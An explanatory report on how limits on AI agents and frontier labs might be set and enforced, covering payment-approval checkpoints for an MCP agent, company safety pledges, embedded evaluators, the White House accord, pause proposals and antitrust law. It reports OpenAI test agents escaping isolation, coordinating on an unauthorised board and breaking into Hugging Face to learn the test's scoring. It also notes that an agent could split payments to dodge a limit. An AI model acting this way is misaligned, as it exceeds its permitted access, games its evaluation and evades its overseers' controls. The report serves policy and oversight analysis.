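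The payment provider, such as a bank or card processor, can hold the payment until a manager confirms it in the provider's app. Businesses already use this kind of control on payments that employees start. The provider doesn't need to know about MCP, or even that an agent is involved. But it sees little more than an amount and a recipient, so the manager has less information for judging the refund.

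The agent could get around the rule in any of these places by sending two payments of $310, unless the rule counts related payments together. The table shows how each version would handle three other problems.

| Problem | Host | Payments server | Extension | Payment provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator switches off approvals in the host | Fails | Works if managers approve on a separate page | Works if the server can verify the approval record | Works |
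| The agent pays through the provider's website | Fails unless the host also checks browser actions | Fails | Fails | Works |
| The agent uses a second payment provider | Works if the host recognises the payment tool | Fails | Works if the second server requires it too | Fails |

The shop would be safest with the rule in both the host and the payment provider, because the host can apply it to all of one agent's tools and the provider can apply it to every route to one account. Neither requires a change to MCP.

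The example also suggests that some conduct limits don't need an agreement among AI companies. If payment providers required confirmation of large payments, the rule would bind agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, even if one of those companies had refused to sign an agreement. The rule would work because the money has to pass through a provider. Other actions, such as copying sensitive data, may have no such checkpoint.

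### Proposals for identity, records and permissions

Researchers and public bodies have proposed shared systems that would make rules like this easier to check. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents will need shared systems outside themselves, much as the web needs HTTPS for secure connections. They want these systems to link actions to the agents and people responsible, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and remedy harm. For the $620 refund, that could mean a verified link between the billing agent and its operator, an approval step, and a way to reverse a mistaken payment.

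Parts of this exist, but most are optional. Signed Agent Cards can identify an A2A agent's operator. MCP's access tokens can show what someone has permitted a client to do. An official extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, is meant to let a company control its employees' MCP connections through its existing login system. None of these gives an agent one identity that every service recognises.

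Record-keeping is less developed. The NSA recommends that organisations log every tool call, including its exact inputs and the identities involved, because many implementations record little or nothing. It also recommends signing messages and giving them expiry times, so that nobody can alter an old request or send it again. MCP does not require signatures or a full log.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documents a common way to attach trace identifiers, which let an investigator match the host's and server's records of the same call. It also began to retire MCP's own logging feature and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software. These changes resemble the first step in the gradual approach to limits, a common format for recording what agents do. The second step, a duty to keep those records, is still missing.

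Official work began more recently in the United States, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. That month NIST also sought comments on a concept paper about how existing identity and authorization standards could apply to agents. A concept paper comes early in NIST's process and is not binding. Even NIST's standards are usually voluntary for private companies, although government buyers and regulators can require them. NIST is a member of the Agentic AI Foundation, so it can also propose rules through the foundation's working groups.

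### One revision for everyone, and one flaw

The best argument for putting limits in a shared protocol is that one revision can reach thousands of products. When the maintainers released the July specification, they updated its development kits in four programming languages the same day. Many developers can adopt much of a new rule by updating a kit, without designing it themselves.

However, the project now keeps a feature for at least twelve months after deciding to retire it. Servers can speed up the move to a new version by rejecting requests that use an old one. If the most popular services all did so, AI companies would have to update their products or lose access, which would help enforce a safety rule. But a service that does this too early would turn away its own customers, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

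A strict rule could also drive developers away from the protocol. If MCP required a person to approve every action and the command line didn't, some developers would switch to the command line, and their agents might end up with fewer restrictions than before. The maintainers therefore have to keep any mandatory limit from making MCP harder to use than the alternatives.

Products that share a protocol also share its flaws. Suppose ten products each have their own connector, and each connector has an independent 5 percent chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year. At least one product has a 40 percent chance of being affected, but there is almost no chance that all ten are. If all ten rely on the same code, the chance of any flaw falls to 5 percent, but that flaw affects every product at once. Sharing code therefore leaves the average at half an affected product a year but raises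 the chance of a failure across the whole industry, which a safety rule is supposed to prevent.

The 5 percent might be lower for shared code, because more people inspect it and one repair, such as the issuer check of July 2026, can serve everyone. But a repair helps only where someone installs it, and the NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. Those servers are likely to miss both the repairs and any new limits.

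## What companies have agreed about limits so far

AI companies have made several joint promises about limits since 2024, but none of the main ones sets a penalty for breaking it. Most of the promises concern process, such as writing safety policies, running tests and showing outsiders some of the results. When a company has slowed down, it has done so alone and on its own schedule.

### Promises before the summer of 2026

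At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety policy by February 2025 setting out the level at which it would consider its models' risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

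That last promise is a development limit, and few later ones are as strict. However, each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it. Several companies missed the deadline for publishing a policy and faced only some criticism. Outsiders could see whether a company had published a policy, but they had no comparable way to find out whether the company was following it.

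Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Its members work together on safety research and compare practices, and in March 2025 they agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Companies can easily accept this kind of cooperation because learning about a competitor's security flaw doesn't oblige anyone to delay a product.

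In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, which OpenAI described as the first exercise of its kind. Both tested only models that were already public. The tests could therefore reveal weaknesses in the models, but they couldn't show whether either company had tested a model properly before releasing it.

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company added a condition. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a post on the forum LessWrong that imagines the new policy in action, quotes the clause that applies when Anthropic does have a lead. The company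 must then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it has used up its lead.

Anthropic now promises to hold back only while doing so doesn't put it behind its competitors. This promise is easier to keep than the old one, but it depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, which Anthropic itself estimates.

### The Hugging Face incident

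In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked.

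The agents broke an access limit that OpenAI had set for its own test, not one that companies had agreed on. Outside investigators had little time to find out why the limit failed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days on site, then invited them back, for six days in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

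The incident helped change what the leaders of both companies said in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it as one of two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He offers no calculation for his estimate. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, so he would probably have moved towards slowing down even without the incident.

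When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two to study them would greatly reduce the risk.

OpenAI first responded by delaying its own work. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in training (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), and in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its president, Greg Brockman, also said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* (Business Today, 2026). OpenAI decided when each pause began and ended, and it had not promised any other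 company that it would pause.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which AI employees called for an international framework, had already shown that some of the people building the models would support a limit. But the employees signed for themselves, so the letter did not commit their employers to anything.

Amodei's September essay links to the letter's website and proposes three steps:

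1. Each leading AI company gives embedded evaluators, meaning outside safety assessors, continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. Amodei considered this step the key to verifying any promise about pace, because the evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. He warned that some forms of coordination in the second step were legally difficult and would need government support, partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to.

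Sam Altman replied the same day. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* (2026) quotes him as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier", and he pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. That pledge was specific enough for people to compare with OpenAI's later actions. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right"; Musk made no promise in the post.

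### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators on 15 October, 33 days after the essay. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic fears the design could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

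The publication rules bar Anthropic from vetoing METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms followed hard negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

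METR is the only evaluator with this much access to Anthropic. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), from AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, and on Mother Jones' account.

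| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with OpenAI choosing which staff it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | Only that one run in the first phase |
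| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This is useful work, but it isn't what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak may well have a grievance, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

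OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Apollo can also tell the public when OpenAI has refused to confirm something an employee said, so OpenAI can't hide every restriction.

The more serious gap, which Mowshowitz points out, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the first task in Amodei's description of the assessors' role. If OpenAI promised other companies that it would delay a model, its current assessors would have no clear mandate to find out whether it had kept its word. METR's team at Anthropic is much closer to having such a mandate.

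### The White House accord

The broadest agreement among rival AI companies on controlling their models is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

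Each company promised four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.
- An internal team will make sure that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

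The first layer includes the closest thing to a shared limit on agents. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Hugging Face attack would clearly have broken this promise. Less dramatic cases would be harder to judge because the accord lets each company decide which uses of a system it intended.

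Companies also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) reports that the text establishes no common auditor or testing method, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Six auditors could therefore test for different things and all report that the controls work.

At first the accord had no timetable. The companies and the administration set dates at a meeting on 3 December, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

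| Deadline | What the companies will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

These dates make compliance with the accord easier to check, because the public can see whether a company has named an auditor. The dates don't set how strict the minimum standards must be, and the announced terms include no fine or other sanction for a company that misses a deadline. According to the accord, it may later make sense to turn its steps into law.

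The accord may also have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than Altman had pledged 17 days earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) quotes the company as linking its four assessors to the accord, which requires independent assessment but not employee-like access. So OpenAI could plausibly keep its promise to the White House without fully keeping Altman's.

### Two proposals on 30 November

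Amodei and OpenAI both published proposals for wider limits on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei argued that legislation should include at least five elements. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

1. Companies must assess risks before they start to train a leading model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and must disclose serious incidents.
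2. The government, or auditors it approves, must test models, and the authorities can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Companies must accept embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model must wait about 60 to 90 days before it can help improve the next generation, and the authorities can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can block the training or use of a model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting the matching safety standards.

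The rules would apply only to companies whose models are at or near the highest level of capability. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

The fourth element, a fixed wait, is the most direct limit on pace because it sets a minimum time between model generations. Gupta (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Without a minimum, if each new model helps to build the next one faster, the time between generations could shrink until people cannot study one model before its successor arrives.

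Anthropic is trying a rule that makes it wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. The wait is at most about a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants Congress to impose. Anthropic would lose more by waiting alone than alongside its competitors, which may explain the difference.

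Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

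Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If he is right, a six-week delay is substantial, because a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposes a limit on how capable models become, while Amodei's waiting period limits how fast they improve. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The first principle they suggest is a limit on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a company should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

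Such thresholds need a common measure, and OpenAI proposes perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

For example, a model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

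Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and gives a continuous scale, so companies could in principle use it to define a threshold. But scores are comparable only if companies use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. A company close to a limit would also have a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it is. And two models with the same perplexity can behave very differently as agents, because later training and tools also affect what they do.

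OpenAI has published its own perplexity scores over time, although they are commercially sensitive. It suggests that the first threshold should depend on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, but it has not proposed a number for any threshold or said who would check compliance. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

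Both companies therefore say they want limits that would also bind their competitors. Amodei is asking for legislation, while OpenAI's statement calls on developers to work together on common standards and doesn't mention legislation.

### What companies released in the meantime

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to a Freedom Bunker article that is hostile to Amodei's plan. Google says that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google had signed both the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, but neither has a rule about pace, so these releases broke no promise to slow down.

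Anthropic kept releasing models too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) points out that Claude Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after Amodei's first essay and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. By the end of November, Anthropic had put some newer models on hold until it could better detect misuse. Companies pretrain models long before selling them, so a delay in November would mostly affect sales in 2027.

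### Whether outsiders can verify a delay

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to proceed. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because the company decides which research is exempt as safety work.

Some outside evidence supports the delay. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. False statements in such a document carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. The filing doesn't establish the exact dates or how much safer the delay made the model.

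Embedded evaluators could check more. METR's team arrived before training was planned to start in November, so it might have been able to see the original schedule and could later see whether training began in January. It could also check the 14-day rule if it had records of which models researchers used for which projects. Anthropic would have to give METR the relevant records, and METR would have to examine the question and publish an answer. OpenAI's assessors would find this much harder under their current terms.

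Anthropic has delayed products before. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. He has also said that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably lost a large part of its lead by doing so. These cases make the latest delay more believable, but what is known about them comes mostly from Anthropic itself.

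### Whether rules would entrench large companies

The venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences, which many Americans associate with queues and paperwork. Sacks has also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it uses fear of AI to obtain rules that burden smaller competitors. Kahn replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

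Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, made a similar argument about the November essay. He said that rules aimed only at the leading companies, which can afford large legal teams, would let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objected that Amodei said nothing about controlling the officials who would control AI.

Supporters of regulation can point out that California's AI safety law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act apply many of their duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups doubt whether this protects them from the cost of complying. The exemption also means that a company with little revenue might train a dangerous model without being subject to those duties.

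Amodei's rules differ in how much they would entrench large companies. Audits and risk reports favour the largest companies because they cost a small company a larger share of its income. A waiting period could instead help the leader's competitors, which would have 60 to 90 days to catch up if only models that advance the state of the art had to wait.

### Whether voluntary promises can survive holdouts

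OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. It said its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can make Google, Meta or xAI accept a similar disadvantage.

Amodei's answer is what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. The record on embedded evaluators partly supports this argument. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on the same day, and two months later OpenAI had four assessors. But OpenAI copied the announcement more closely than the access, and its statement of 30 November did not match Anthropic's six-week delay.

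Legislation could bind American holdouts, though they might comply only formally. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that he can't see how to write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they chose to. He adds that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. Audits would have the same problem unless the authorities were willing to block a model over an auditor's findings.

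American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if American companies made no other progress during them, although they could still improve their models without using the newest one. He wants to protect the lead with export controls on chips while the United States seeks an agreement with China. That would give American companies more time, but they would still depend on a lead that might shrink.

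### How the arrangements compare

The table compares these arrangements with the Agentic AI Foundation, using MCP to represent the foundation. Rival companies adopted MCP before the foundation existed, so its time is counted from the protocol's release. The times for the other arrangements are less comparable than they look. Anthropic could bring in METR within five weeks partly because it didn't need any competitor's consent, while the accord required six companies to agree on the same text.

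| Arrangement | Members | Subject | Who checks | Penalty for a breach | Time from proposal to working practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation (MCP) | 305 in October 2026 | How agents connect to tools | The software on the other side of the connection | The connection fails | Under five months for OpenAI and Google to commit to MCP |
| Seoul commitments | 16 companies at signing | Safety policies and intolerable risks | Each company, though anyone can see whether it has published a policy | None beyond criticism | Nine months to the deadline for policies |
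| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies by May 2024 | Safety research and reports of threats | The members | None announced | 20 months from founding to the agreement on sharing information |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, with others at lower tiers | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR | Critical findings that Anthropic can't veto | 33 days |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI and four organisations | Selected models, tests and training runs | The assessors, within agreed limits | Critical findings, subject to limits on publication | 65 days to signed agreements, with less access than Altman pledged |
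| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls and audits | An auditor that each company hires, and a board committee | None announced | 93 days to the first deadline |
| Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day rule | Anthropic | When training starts and how new models assist research | Anthropic, and possibly METR | None | The delay is under way and the rule is on trial |
| Amodei's five principles | None yet | Risk assessment, audits and the pace of development | Public authorities and approved auditors, if enacted | An order blocking the model, if enacted | Not in practice |
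| OpenAI's shared capability limits | None yet | How capable models may become | Not specified | Not specified | Not in practice |

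## How antitrust law treats standards and limits

US antitrust law treats a shared protocol more leniently than a shared slowdown. Companies that share a protocol such as MCP agree on how their products connect and still compete on everything else. If they agree to slow down, they are agreeing to give customers less, or to make them wait longer for it. Antitrust law exists largely to stop such agreements, and good motives are only a weak defence.

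### The two tests in the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained competition. A company that decides alone to hold back a product doesn't break section 1.

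Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. The plaintiff must first show harm, such as higher prices or worse products. The companies can then show a benefit, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved it with less harm. Under the per se rule, courts condemn an agreement without considering its justification. They reserve this rule for agreements that almost always hurt customers, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output.

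Losing is expensive under either test. Suppose four AI companies together have 10 million paying subscribers at $20 a month, and a jury decides that a six-month slowdown made each subscription worth 5 percent less. Each subscriber lost $1 a month for six months, so the total loss is $60 million. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their loss, here $180 million, and can collect all of it from any one of the companies.

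### Why shared protocols usually pass

MCP is easy to defend under the rule of reason. Anyone can use it for free, and any company can still build a competing protocol, so a plaintiff would struggle to show harm. The companies could also argue that MCP saves developers from building connectors they would otherwise need. Courts have generally been sympathetic to technical standards when the organisation setting them decides on technical merit and stops companies with a stake in the outcome from rigging it.

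Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must judge the standards work of qualifying organisations under the rule of reason. If one of these organisations also notifies the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), within 90 days of starting the work, plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss. In the example, that would be $60 million instead of $180 million.

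The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) probably does not qualify. The Act covers organisations that develop voluntary standards by consensus, through an open process with a balance of interests, due process and a right of appeal. AAIF membership is open, but its eight platinum members fill the whole Technical Committee, and each project's maintainers decide what goes into its protocol. A court might not consider that a balanced process. The Act also excludes the companies that take part in a standards organisation, so Anthropic and OpenAI could owe triple damages even if the AAIF did qualify. This may not matter much, because a court would probably apply the rule of reason to MCP anyway.

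### How a standard becomes unlawful

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988, shows how companies can misuse a standard. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and proposed that the code approve it. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal. It lost 394 to 390.

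Allied Tube lost even though the steel companies had raised a safety concern, that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes, and had followed the association's voting rules. Antitrust law lets competitors lobby the government together, and Allied Tube argued that its aim had been to influence the governments that adopt the code. The Court disagreed, saying that packing a private association's meeting was not the same as lobbying a legislature.

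A comparable abuse at the AAIF might be an authorization rule that only the platinum members' login systems could satisfy. The protocol's July 2026 rule, which requires clients to check who issued a permission, is much safer legally because any company can follow it. Members would also face more antitrust risk if they promised one another not to support competing protocols, since that agreement would restrict what each could sell.

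### Why a joint delay may count as cutting output

The legal danger for a slowdown comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the body that governs American college sport had limited how many football games its members could televise. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Court's explanation that the per se rule ordinarily applies to output limits "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". He points out that a joint pause would look like such a limit, because rival companies would be promising one another to hold back new models.

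In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Supreme Court judged the NCAA's limits on televised football under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, because college teams have to agree on some things, such as the rules of the game, to have any football to sell. The Court still found the limits unlawful. AI companies would find it harder to have their agreements judged under the rule of reason, because each can sell a model without its competitors' agreement.

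They could also argue that it isn't obvious that output would fall, since customers could still buy as much use of existing models as they liked during a pause. And courts are reluctant to apply the per se rule to kinds of agreement they have little experience with, and they have no experience with a pause in AI development.

Companies might still lose even if they persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous in their industry.

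A pause after a specific failed test is easier to defend than the engineers' ban, which covered safe projects as well as dangerous ones. Companies could argue that the tests give customers better products, a benefit courts recognise. Felstead thinks courts might also treat such a pause more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. But a favourable ruling might come only after years of litigation, and that prospect alone can deter companies.

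### A pause triggered by a failed test

The most developed proposal for a pause comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Felstead describes how it would work:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and look for ways to make it safe.
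5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

The third step causes most of the legal trouble. If company 1's model fails a safety test on cyberattacks, company 2 has to stop work too, even if its own model hasn't failed any test. The legal risk depends on what makes company 2 stop, which differs between versions of the scheme.

| Version | Why company 2 pauses | Felstead's assessment |
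|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | It decides to, under public pressure | Little legal risk, because there is no agreement, but a company that pauses alone achieves little |
| Auditor-run | It has a contract with an auditor that the other companies also use | More defensible than a direct contract, but one company's failure still reduces another's output |
| Contractual | It has promised its competitors | A serious risk that a court would apply the per se rule |

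The auditor-run version avoids a direct contract between competitors, but courts can still find an agreement among companies that each deal with the same middleman. Courts look for signs that each company joined because the others were joining. A cautious AI company would probably want its contract to take effect only once its competitors had signed. That condition would make joining much safer, but it would also be good evidence that the companies had agreed with one another.

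Felstead makes a broader version of this point. A pause works better if companies commit to it, notify one another of failures, verify compliance and punish anyone who breaks it, but all of these features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", which a plaintiff would also want to establish. Companies that want a credible pause have to create the kind of records that companies secretly fixing prices try not to leave.

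The conflict is less severe when a company only has its own promises verified. METR's team can check whether Anthropic keeps to a delay it announced on its own, and no competitor has to agree. Other companies could read the findings and decide independently what to do. This might be enough for companies that would gladly wait if others did, but it doesn't oblige unwilling companies to wait.

### Buist v. Anthropic

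On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

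The plaintiffs each pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that a slowdown makes those subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that, by their account, Amodei proposed the agreement in his essay, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, confirmed that they agreed the same day.

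The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports. They have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and in their words, the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They draw particular attention to what the companies said about antitrust law:

- On 12 September, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".
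- On 14 September, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation.
- On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs present this sequence as proof that the companies knew their plan was legally risky and went ahead anyway. If a court accepts that argument, a company would take a risk just by asking in public whether a safety agreement was lawful.

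The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they may not need to. They argue that antitrust law does "not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They also say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Court drew the same line between lobbying and private agreement in *Allied Tube*.

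The early dispute has been about procedure. SpaceXAI asked the court to separate it from the case and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. Many consumer contracts require arbitration and prevent customers from suing as a group. The plaintiffs opposed the request on 27 October, as Koenig (2026) reported. In the latest known ruling, the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. A ruling of that kind doesn't decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

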